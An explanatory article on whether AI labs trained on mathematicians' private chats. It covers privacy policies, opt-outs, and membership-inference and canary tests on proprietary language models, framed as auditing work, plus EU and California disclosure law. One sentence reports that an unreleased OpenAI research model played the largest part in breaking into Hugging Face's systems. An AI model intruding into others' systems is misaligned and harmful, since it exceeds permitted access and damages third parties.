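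| Human review | For abuse, support and legal matters; for model improvement unless the user opts out | Yes, to improve models (as Anthropic told Cox, 2026) | For quality unless Keep activity is off; for safety regardless | Not reported |
| Business and API accounts | No training unless the customer opts in | No training unless the customer opts in, joins a partner programme or sends feedback (undated) | Different terms may apply; the administrator controls the activity setting (undated) | Not reported separately |

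The feedback exception is the easiest to trigger by accident. A mathematician who has opted out and clicks the thumbs-up under a useful step may hand over the whole conversation, including the draft at the top. Feedback to Google can also include the previous day's chats and any files in them.

Anthropic's safety exception is harder for a user to predict. The company's help page describes it as training models for the team that enforces its rules. The privacy policy is broader. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, captured the version effective July 8, 2026. Under that version, Anthropic will use flagged conversations, even after a user opts out, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies "or advance AI safety research". Most mathematics is unlikely to trigger a safety filter, but someone looking for weaknesses in a cipher might have reason to worry.

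### What a user can verify

A user can see that the training switch is off, but if the lab then left that account's chats in a training set by mistake, nothing on the user's screen would change. None of the three labs' help pages mentions a receipt, such as a list of the conversations selected for training or a confirmation that none were.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history at once, and the lab promises to remove its own copy within 30 days. OpenAI makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and disassociated from the account. It doesn't offer a way to find out which chats these are, so someone who deletes a year of drafts can't tell whether OpenAI erased the text or kept it without their name.

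OpenAI's promises about human access are more specific. Authorised staff and contractors may open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, fix faults, handle legal matters, or, if the user hasn't opted out, improve model performance. The list doesn't include helping OpenAI's own researchers with a theorem, unless "improve model performance" is read very broadly. OpenAI adds that "we monitor and log all access to user content". If it was already doing so in late summer, there should be a log covering the Navier–Stokes effort. Users can't see that log, and it is unclear whether it would also show a program or an agent opening a file, because OpenAI's statement appears in a passage about access by people.

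According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, users can also request a copy of their data, object to the company's use of it or ask for its deletion, but these rights "are limited" and applying them to training data is complex. A request would also not return derived data that is no longer linked to the user's account.

Promises to business customers are firmer but no easier to check. When Anthropic began keeping data from its strongest models for 30 days, it denied wanting the data for training. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, quotes the company as saying it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". That wording would be hard to reinterpret if someone later found a counterexample. A false privacy promise can have legal consequences, but only if someone discovers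 that it is false.

### Phrases the policies leave open

In its Navier–Stokes caveat, OpenAI linked the words "improve our models" to its policy page on model training. On that page, OpenAI says ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it", but doesn't say what form the training takes.

In 2023, Willison wanted to reassure people who feared that chatbots would repeat their secrets, but found that he couldn't. In *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, Willison (2023) describes his best clue to how OpenAI used customers' input, a 2022 account of how the company built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Human workers had written model answers to customers' prompts and ranked the model's own attempts, and OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. He took this as a hint that the company wasn't moving towards training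 its models on raw conversations, but admitted that he was guessing. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Willison asked how likely it was that, if he used ChatGPT to partly solve a Millennium Prize problem, his work would help a later model solve it for someone else first.

The answer depends on what a policy means by "improve". Counting how often people ask for help with proofs would improve a product without revealing anyone's lemma. Training a model on a user's lemma until the model can prove it would also count as an improvement. A user can't tell which of these the lab did with a particular session.

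"May use" has a similar gap, because it permits the lab to use chats without showing whether it has done so. King and colleagues treat such wording as evidence of practice unless the company disclaims it, which seems fair for chats in general. But users can't tell from it whether a lab used a particular conversation, since the wording would be true whether the lab took every eligible session or one in a million.

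"De-identified" is the most troublesome term, because whether the opt-out applies at all may depend on it. In its privacy policy for South Korea, dated April 1, 2026, OpenAI (2026) reserves the right to aggregate or de-identify personal data and use it to improve its services and "to conduct research". King and colleagues quote nearly the same sentence from the company's general policy. The clause doesn't mention the opt-out, which comes up only in the next paragraph, on training with users' content. The clause could cover only usage statistics, or it could let OpenAI strip the names from an opted-out conversation and keep using the rest. The first reading fits better with the plain promise that new conversations won't be used for training after an opt-out, but the clause doesn't rule out the second.

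Google is more explicit about the exception, but not about its size. It warns that a user's settings "don't control processing of your chats to create anonymised data" for improving Google services. It also promises that, with Keep activity off and no feedback, future chats won't train its AI models. Both statements are true if the anonymised data never reaches a model, and could technically be true if Google stops regarding the data as the user's chats once it has anonymised them. Google doesn't specify which explanation applies.

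Two of these promises also make it harder to answer a question like Buckmaster's. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it. That protects users from snooping, but tracing a training example back to Buckmaster's account would look a lot like re-identification, even if he had asked for it. Anthropic de-links chats from the user's ID before using them, but promises to exclude those chats from future training if the user later opts out. To do that, it must either keep some other link to the account or check the user's settings before removing the link. Anthropic doesn't explain which. If it keeps a link, it could also use that link to tell users which of their chats it had trained on.

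### What a researcher can do now

The simplest step is to opt out before the first session, since a later opt-out at OpenAI or Google doesn't cover earlier sessions. For Codex, that means checking both settings. Every collaborator has to do the same, because a single account that hasn't opted out can leave a shared draft unprotected. After that, users mainly need to avoid the feedback buttons and start new threads instead of reviving old ones. Dated screenshots of the settings and a saved copy of the conversations would establish what the lab was entitled to do and what text to look for, though they won't prove what the lab did.

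OpenAI's Temporary Chat, Google's temporary chats and Anthropic's Incognito chats are not used for training while they remain temporary, even if the account's training setting is on. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. These modes suit a quick question about an unpublished lemma better than a year-long project, where the user needs the earlier chats.

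With a business or API account, the default switches to not training on the user's chats. Many academics can get such an account through their university. OpenAI excludes ChatGPT Edu from training by default, and Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to Claude for Education. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' sessions unless they join its partner programme, opt in or send feedback. The lab still stores the data for a while. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days for the API, with exceptions for enforcing its rules and complying with the law. Users with an account through an institution must also trust that institution, though it isn't competing to prove the theorem. On a work or school account, Google lets the administrator decide the activity settings, and the user may not be able to see how long Google keeps the chats.

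Some organisations can ask for zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. This would do more than an opt-out, because it would prevent later run-time access to a draft as well as training on it. But customers can't observe the deletion, and Willing advises buyers to ask exactly what "zero" includes, since a provider could discard the prompts and keep logs, metadata or safety signals.

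Zero retention also depends on which model the customer wants. OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible. Anthropic withheld the option from its strongest models in June 2026, then reversed that decision in September after talks with more than 100 enterprise customers. As of late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a default 30-day minimum retention period for Fable and Mythos, with zero retention available to eligible customers for a limited time. Anthropic is replacing this arrangement with a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Banks and hospitals had the leverage to win these terms, but a mathematician paying for a subscription out of a research grant doesn't, and probably wouldn't qualify for them.

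The only protection users can fully check is running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computer. If the computer is disconnected from the network, it can't send the draft to anyone. Willison recommended this in 2023 but conceded that such models weren't yet anywhere near as capable as the best closed ones, and capability matters a great deal when the task is an unsolved problem. If users rent a server to run a larger open model, the company that owns the server could read their data.

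King and colleagues mention a company called Tinfoil as a possible compromise and describe its approach as verifiably private. Tinfoil runs models inside secure hardware enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading what is inside. The user would then rely on the hardware and its checks instead of a privacy policy, but none of the leading labs' terms offers this for an ordinary personal account.

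## What can be tested without the lab's help

Users who can't inspect a lab's records can still query its models. If a lab trained a model on someone's draft, the model may predict the text of that draft slightly better than it predicts similar texts it wasn't trained on. Researchers have been trying to measure this difference for about ten years.

### How membership inference works

In membership inference, a tester uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given text was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues did this for models that sort records into categories, including one for hospital discharges. They could only submit a record and read the prediction, so they trained a second model to recognise how a model's predictions differ between records it was trained on and other records.

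For a language model, the score usually comes from the probability the model gives each token in a text, based on the tokens before it. The tester averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, which is low when the probabilities are high. Training on a text lowers its loss, at least a little. But a common phrase like "let epsilon be greater than zero" has a low loss in any model trained on a few analysis textbooks, so the tester needs to know what the loss would have been if the lab had left the text out.

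The most direct way to find out whether a model was trained on a text is to train reference models, which are similar models with and without the text in their training data. Outsiders can't do this for a frontier model, so they compare the text with others the model can't have seen, often ones published after its training data ends. The two groups should differ only in whether the lab trained on them, which is hard to arrange. Newer texts mention newer events and products, so a test that separates the groups may only be distinguishing old texts from new ones.

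Researchers often summarise the result as an AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", also called AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen text the model trained on gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen text it didn't train on. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the test always ranks the pair correctly. The AUROC measures how well the test separates the two groups, not the probability that any particular text was in the training data.

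### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on paywalled text, which is closer to unpublished work than the web pages and bestsellers used in most such studies. The test used 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, divided into 13,962 paragraphs of roughly 120 words. The publisher gives away the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, but OpenAI had no licence for the rest.

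*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test whether a model was trained on a text, using only the model's answers. The tester shows the model an original passage and three paraphrases written by another model, then asks which is the original. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the tester repeats the question in all 24 possible orders and records how often the model picks the original. Duarte and colleagues found that ChatGPT identified nearly 80% of the tested passages from *The Hobbit*, while people did poorly at the same task.

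Rosenblat and colleagues averaged the results for each book, then compared books published before the model's training cutoff with books published after it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had an AUROC of 0.82 for the non-public text and 0.64 for the public text. On the non-public text, the smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.54, both close to chance.

The result for GPT-4o depends on only 24 books, because the researchers left out books from the cutoff year and two they had set aside for calibration. Only five of the 24 were published after the cutoff, which makes 95 possible pairs of an older and a newer book. For non-public text, the AUROC of 0.82 means that the older book scored higher in about 78 of those pairs. For public text, the AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to about 61. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 0.96 for non-public text and 0.36 to 0.93 for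 public text. For single paragraphs of non-public text, the AUROC was only 0.64.

Two of the five supposedly unseen books had also been partly available before the cutoff, through the publisher's early-release programme. This probably made the test look weaker than it was, since dropping one of them raised GPT-4o's overall AUROC from 0.79 to 0.86. But Tim O'Reilly, one of the study's authors, runs the publishing company, and if even his team had trouble finding books that a model certainly hadn't seen, other testers will too.

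GPT-4o also picked the original 78% of the time in books it supposedly hadn't seen, when guessing would give 25%, because it was good at telling human prose from a paraphrase. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked it only 31% of the time. The researchers estimate that the method could stop working on single paragraphs once the rate for unseen books passes 96%, and today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o.

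The gap between public and non-public text has not held up well. When the AI Disclosures Project announced its study, *Did OpenAI train on copyrighted book content?* (2025), it presented the gap as a main finding, because one would expect a model to know the free text better. But the free text consists largely of chapter openings, which have their own style. A revised version of the paper compares the last free passage in each chapter with the first paid one and reports AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.74, so the gap disappeared. The paper now treats the gap as "secondary and descriptive".

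The main result is better supported. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the books 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUROC as high as 0.82. Paraphrases from two other models gave similar or better separation. GPT-4o probably recognised some of the paid text, but the test doesn't show how that text reached the model. One possible source is LibGen, a pirate library that had all the books. Rosenblat and colleagues also suggest that excerpts could have come from users' queries, the route that worries the mathematicians.

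### How well the tests work on large models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested membership inference under nearly ideal conditions. They trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters, so they could compare each text's scores in models trained with and without it. When the target model went through its data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUROC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the billion-parameter model.

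Repetition made texts easier to detect. Training a small model on half as much data, but going through it twice, raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts from late in training also tended to be easier to detect, which would help a test for very recent drafts. But someone testing a frontier model from outside has no reference models and doesn't know the training recipe.

The signal from any single text weakens as labs train larger models on more data with fewer repetitions. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have responded by pooling evidence from many texts. Pooling explains why whole O'Reilly books gave clearer results than paragraphs. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied DE-COP to 600 single passages with GPT-3.5 and got scores between about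 58 and 63 out of 100. A mathematician would have plenty of text to pool from a year of drafts, but not from one short lemma.

Pooling doesn't fix an unfair comparison set, though. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that convincing evidence requires a known false-positive rate, which is the chance of a positive result when the lab never trained on the text. Measuring that rate would require versions of the same model trained without the text, which only the lab could make.

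An author might try comparing a model's response to the final text with its response to earlier drafts that were never shared. Zhang and colleagues explain why this can fail even if the author chose the final version at random. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list that also included "Leo Osborne", and a lab then removed every page of her books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites that use that name.

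Tests can also flag text that merely resembles something in the training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that this happened often. This matters for a researcher like Thom, whose private chats developed ideas from his published papers. A test might flag the chats even if the model was trained only on the papers.

### Markers planted in advance

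Before uploading a draft, a user can add a randomly chosen marker, called a canary, and keep a list of the other markers they could just as easily have picked. The unused markers provide a fair comparison. If a model later assigns the canary a higher probability than nearly all of them, this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a canary test has a false-positive rate of at most *k*/*N* if the user picks the marker at random from *N* candidates and counts a hit only when it ranks among the *k* most familiar to the model. A six-digit number has a million possible values, so counting only a top-ten rank as a hit gives a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 100,000.

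The guarantee holds only if the marker was chosen at random and did not influence anything else in the training data. The user also has to be able to prove which marker they picked, and *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) suggests sealing the details in escrow beforehand. Ranking a million candidates requires access to the model's probabilities, which chat apps don't normally show. Without them, the user could plant many markers and ask the model to pick each one out from a few decoys. This test is best run in a mode that the lab excludes from training, since it puts the markers into a new conversation.

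*ContextLeak* (2025) uses random characters, strings of rare words and false facts as canaries. Weinberg adds unusual word order and identifiers in code comments, which would be easy to hide in a Codex project. He reports that his markers remain detectable after complete paraphrasing, but he simulated the scores using assumptions based on earlier studies and didn't train any models, so the result largely reflects those assumptions.

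The best marker for detecting whether a model trained directly on unpublished work may work poorly if the model trained only on text derived from that work. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that text written by a model can reveal a good deal about the real data the model was trained on. But the stranger a canary (a planted marker) was, the less it influenced that text and the harder it was to detect. A false remark about the mathematics might survive rewriting better than a random string, though it could also mislead the AI tool the author is using.

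A hit on a canary would be strong evidence that the lab had trained on the session or on something made from it, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned the proof strategy from that session. A miss would be very weak evidence against training, because a marker that appears once may leave no measurable trace, and a privacy filter might mistake a random string for a password and delete it. Canaries also don't detect run-time access unless the agent copies one into its published work.

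Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a statistical bias towards words chosen with a secret key. They cite detection with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked, but one person's drafts would be a far smaller share of a frontier model's data. The other is extraction, where a short prompt makes a model produce a long passage of the private text. It is too late to add a canary to the sessions in dispute, but extraction needs no preparation, so someone who planted nothing can still try it.

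### How a 1% error rate can mislead

When the training data is a tiny fraction of the texts one might test, a test can be wrong most of the times it flags a text as training data, even if its false-positive rate is low. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, warn that this can happen even when the test has a high AUC.

Suppose 10,000 researchers each test one unpublished draft. The test detects half of the drafts that the lab trained on, a generous assumption given the results above, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. All the numbers in this table are invented.

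| Invented example | Lab used few drafts | Lab used many drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Drafts the lab trained on | 20 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 10 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | About 100 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 9% | About 93% |

If the lab trained on only 20 drafts, about ten out of every eleven researchers whose test came back positive would be wrong to conclude that the lab had trained on their work. The test is equally accurate in both columns, which differ in how many drafts the lab used, and outsiders don't know that number.

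A canary with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce only about 0.1 false alarms across all 10,000 drafts, so almost any alarm would be worth taking seriously. It might still miss most of the drafts the lab had used.

### Why the disputed models are hard to test

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, nobody outside the company could query the internal model that produced it. A public successor would have had more training, perhaps on the papers that Buckmaster and Alpöge have since released, so if it recognised their argument, it could have learned it there. A model can similarly learn about Harry Potter without training on the books. Thom can at least query Astra, though not the earlier version that found the group.

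The drafts are also awkward to test because OpenAI's models helped write them. A later OpenAI model would probably predict text by GPT-5.6 Sol well even if the company had never trained on the pair's sessions, particularly if it had trained the later model on other text by GPT-5.6, as it did with Astra. A fair comparison would need text by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same mathematics, from sessions that OpenAI definitely hadn't used for training.

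The larger problem is that these tests mostly measure a model's familiarity with wording, while Buckmaster and Thom worry about ideas. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrased texts and ran nine membership tests using the originals. The tests became much weaker, even though the models had kept the underlying content.

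*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence in the other direction, reporting that its test's scores barely fell after paraphrasing. But in that experiment the tester's copy was paraphrased and the training data still contained the original, whereas a lab making derived data rewrites the text before training. A lab that turns a session into fifty practice problems also changes far more than the wording, which would leave very little for a test using the original draft to detect. The lab may do this simply to make better training data, without meaning to hide the source.

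### Similar methods as evidence

This leaves the published proofs. Buckmaster took the shared use of a force as a warning sign. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the overlap would have been without access to the pair's work. If, to use invented numbers, nine out of ten labs with access to the drafts would use a force, and six out of ten without access would too, then seeing a force would multiply the odds of access by only 1.5.

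There are good reasons to think a lab could have arrived at using a force independently. OpenAI says it gave the four official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, so any group looking for a counterexample already had a force in its statement. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their work, and Buckmaster himself credits them with the basic idea.

Outsiders also see only the route that succeeded, though the agents may have tried many others that failed. If a force makes the problem much easier, independent groups that solve it will tend to use one.

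Buckmaster still has some grounds for suspicion. The published programme had reached blowup only with rough forces, and he and Alpöge needed most of a year to reach it with smooth ones. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, so the two results have more in common than the word "forced". But two people's progress with earlier models is a poor guide to how quickly 10,000 agents could make the same step with a stronger one.

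OpenAI replies that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result involves no external force. Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved Euler in a totally different way. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a model that can achieve blowup without a force may not need help with the forced problem. The unforced problem is generally harder, since a force of zero is still a smooth force. But the same internal model produced both results, so if training on the pair's work had improved it, that could have helped with Euler too.

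The Euler comparison also leaves out some of the pair's most relevant work. Buckmaster says they believed they had a blowup result for a form of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, though they hadn't finished verifying it in Lean. He thinks this work suggests a path to Euler without a force, so OpenAI's Euler result could still be related to the pair's work even though it has no force. The most useful comparison would be between those unpublished drafts and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Even large differences wouldn't rule out influence, because a draft can show someone that an approach is promising even if they then complete it differently.

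Buckmaster and Alpöge can compare their drafts with OpenAI's published proof themselves. The most informative matches would be details that the mathematics doesn't require, such as an odd choice of constant, an unnecessary lemma or strange notation. Shared mistakes are often the best evidence of copying, but Lean would have caught errors in the steps it checked. They would also have to exclude details that OpenAI's models had suggested to them, since a later model might make the same choices without having seen the drafts. A matching detail that came from one of the two mathematicians and appeared nowhere in the public literature would be hard to explain as coincidence, but it wouldn't show whether the detail had reached OpenAI through stored files, training or a tip.

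The choice of route is more surprising in Thom's case because, as Notebookcheck notes, most researchers favoured a different one. But a model trained on the whole literature may not share specialists' preferences, and if Thom and Kun's approach was the one that worked, a successful search would end with it. The decisive step that Thom identified comes from published work, so its use in the proof is weak evidence that the model drew on his chats. Stronger evidence would be something in the proof that he and his Dresden colleague had worked out only in ChatGPT, for example about expander matching. Thom knows both the proof and the chats well enough to look for this.

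Reports of resemblance are also subject to a selection effect. OpenAI released ten results on August 1, and many mathematicians use ChatGPT for their research. Even if private chats had contributed to none of the results, it would not be surprising if at least one specialist had recently discussed closely related ideas with ChatGPT. That specialist would notice the resemblance and ask about it, while people whose chats didn't resemble the new proofs would have no reason to speak up.

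## What the law makes labs disclose

Some laws make labs describe the kinds of data they train on, and privacy laws let people ask for the data a company holds about them. The disclosure closest to what Buckmaster and Thom wanted would explain what went into a particular result, such as a proof. The EU's and California's rules on training data don't require this.

### The EU's public summary of training content

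The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based, has to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary has to cover every stage of training and be on the company's website by the day the model becomes available in the EU. If the company trains the model further on new data, it may have to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

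The Commission wanted the summaries to help people enforce their rights, including copyright and data protection. It also expected users to benefit from learning whether a company had trained a model on data from its own products. So it intended from the beginning that the summaries would cover user data, although it asks for only "minimal information" about that data in the form.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Nobody could enforce the duty for the first year, and the large labs seem to have taken advantage of this. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by January 12, 2026. They found five, none from a major provider, even though many major providers had released updated models.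 They also drew up 242 checks of a summary's quality. Only 14 concern user data, fewer than for any other part of the form, probably because that part contains so little to check.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, access models, order corrections and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to start with less formal "technical compliance dialogues".

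The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, left all of this in place. It took effect on July 27, 2026 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026), and its best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The same office therefore supervises OpenAI under the Act for both Astra and ChatGPT.

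The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Copyright is of limited help to a mathematician because it can protect the wording of a draft but not the idea for a proof.

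The office also won't investigate what happened to any one draft. The European Commission says the office will supervise the summaries but won't check whether a company trained on specific content. People with a grievance are encouraged to try mediation or the courts.

It isn't obvious where a mathematician would complain about a misleading summary. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool that anyone can use to complain about AI systems, but the summary is required of model providers. Complaints about those providers go through a separate channel, which is for businesses that build on the models. People who work with the providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool, so an OpenAI engineer who knew that a summary was false would have a clearer route to the regulator than the person whose data it left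 out.

The regulator can see more than the public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, model providers must keep technical documentation on their training, testing and validation data and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers must also tell businesses that build on a model what type of data it used, where the data came from and how it was curated. People whose chats were used in the model can see only the public summary.

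### What OpenAI filed for Astra

OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra September 2, 2026, the day before it released the model in the EU, so it met the deadline. It filled in some parts of the form more fully than others.

| Subject | What the template requires | What OpenAI filed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three broad ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens, the top range |
| Commercial licences for data | Yes or no | "Other", a box the template doesn't have, with a comment about partnerships |
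| Private data from third parties | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description of the content | Unnamed partners covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Websites crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Types of site, such as academic repositories, but no domain names |
| Users' interactions with the model | Yes or no | No |
| Users' interactions with other products | Yes or no, with a description | Yes, naming ChatGPT and Codex |
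| Released models used to write synthetic data | Names, with links to their summaries where available | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, without links |
| Other models used to write synthetic data | A description, including their training data where people need it to exercise their rights | Unnamed internal and third-party models, with nothing on their training data |

The two answers about users look contradictory. OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had trained Astra on "user interactions with the AI model (e.g. user input and prompts)", but "Yes" for interactions with its other services and products. Someone who read only the first answer could easily conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on prompts.

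The two answers can both be true if "the AI model" means Astra itself, which it probably does. The latest data in the summary predates Astra's release, so there were no public conversations with Astra to train on. If a mathematician spent the spring talking to GPT-5.6 in Codex, the second answer covers those conversations, because that counts as a different product on the form.

On this reading, the "No" may not stay true for long. The summary also applies to later releases of Astra, and people have been talking to Astra since September. If OpenAI trains one of those releases on their conversations, it will have to change the answer. On another possible reading, any chat inside ChatGPT counts as an interaction with a product and never with a model. A lab using this reading could answer "No" to the first question for almost all of its users indefinitely. The template doesn't clearly exclude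 this reading, and the Commission could fix that by adding the words "this or any other model" to the question.

In the description under the "Yes", OpenAI writes that it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra", subject to users' settings. It doesn't give the number of conversations, their dates or the stage of training. As in a privacy policy, "may use" doesn't show whether OpenAI used any of Thom's conversations, and Buckmaster's question is about a different model. At most, Thom and Buckmaster can conclude that OpenAI doesn't exclude Codex or ChatGPT sessions as a category.

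The answers on synthetic data could matter more. A lab might train one model on sensitive data, have it write examples, and then train a second model only on those examples. The Commission seems to have foreseen this, because the template requires a description of the training data behind unreleased models where this is needed "to avoid circumvention of the disclosure obligations". OpenAI explained what it uses its specialised internal models for, but not what it trained them on. If one of them had learned from users' research sessions and then written practice problems for Astra, the filing would not show it.

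OpenAI's answer on websites contains no domain names, so it doesn't seem to satisfy either version of the Commission's requirement. OpenAI could still defend it, because the Commission's notice is inconsistent. The form's instructions are to list domain names in the pattern "example.com", while the notice describes the same item as "in a summarised narrative form". A proper list would have been useful in these disputes, possibly to OpenAI as well. If it included the preprint servers and blogs where mathematicians discuss their work, it would support the innocent explanation that the model learned a technique from public sources.

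The summary also leaves out data that a model reads while working. The Commission reasoned that the Act mentions only training, so a lab doesn't have to report such data unless the model also learns from it. A lab could therefore fill in the form accurately without disclosing that its agent had read all of someone's drafts. In a footnote, the Commission acknowledges that data read this way may significantly influence what a model produces, and invites labs to disclose it voluntarily.

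### Whether an internal model needs a summary

European lawyers haven't settled whether a provider must publish a summary of the training content for a model it uses only internally. A provider generally has to publish the summary when it places the model on the market, and OpenAI had not released its internal model when it announced the proof.

The Act's recitals explain its rules but aren't themselves binding. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, as given by ai-act-law.eu, states that the duties don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The duties also don't apply to models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Yet the recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The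 Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that a leading lab's strongest internal model probably exceeds.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the arguments for and against including internal models, writing for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The argument for including them starts from the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service, which covers supplying it "for own use in the Union". A model needs other software to do anything useful, and together they form a system. Once a lab uses that system, the model inside it counts as placed on the market under the recital. The duties, including the summary, would then apply.

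The argument against relies on two exceptions. One covers research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The other covers models that a lab builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this second exception narrowly. He borrows the distinction between scientific research and product development from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can involve full-scale production.

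OpenAI could reasonably reply that proving a theorem about fluids is scientific research by any ordinary standard. But the exception depends on what the lab developed the model for, as well as how it used the model. OpenAI describes a new model that turned out to be unusually good at mathematics, which doesn't sound like a model built only for science. Running about 10,000 agents at once is also hard to call laboratory scale, although an analogy with tonnes of chemicals is weak support for that point. The exception for research before release may suit OpenAI better, especially if the model later becomes a product. Where OpenAI ran the agents also matters, because "own use in the Union" would be hard to apply to a project carried out entirely in California.

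The European Commission says in its FAQ that a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU. It adds that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Thom might argue that a model trained on his chats affects his rights, but he would first have to know that OpenAI had trained it on them.

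Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are outside the Act. Andrš wrote the article in response to a security incident in July, in which an unreleased OpenAI research model played the largest confirmed part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. A case like that is more likely to bring the question to court than a dispute over a proof. Even if the Court then ruled that internal models need summaries, Buckmaster would see only the same form filled in again, quite possibly with the same "Yes" on the line for Codex.

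### California's training-data law

California has a similar law, AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law applies to systems released since 2022, so it covers older systems than the EU's rules did at first.

Some of the details California requires would be more useful in these disputes than the EU's. A developer must state when it collected the data, when it first used the datasets, and whether they include personal information. The law defines training to include testing and validation, so the California summary should cover test questions that a lab makes from users' lemmas, while the EU form covers only data used in training.

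But the law requires this information only about whole datasets. A lab could accurately describe hundreds of millions of chats as "conversations with users, collected continuously", which would help Thom no more than the EU summary does. The law also doesn't cover an internal model until Californians can use it. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so enforcement would have to rely on more general laws, such as California's ban on unfair competition.

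Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025. It argued that its choice of training data is a trade secret, that forcing a company to publish it amounts to taking property without compensation, and that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI's argument is weakened by the law's use of the term "high-level", which leaves developers plenty of room to avoid disclosing anything valuable. That room makes the law easier to defend in court, but it also makes the disclosures less useful to everyone else.

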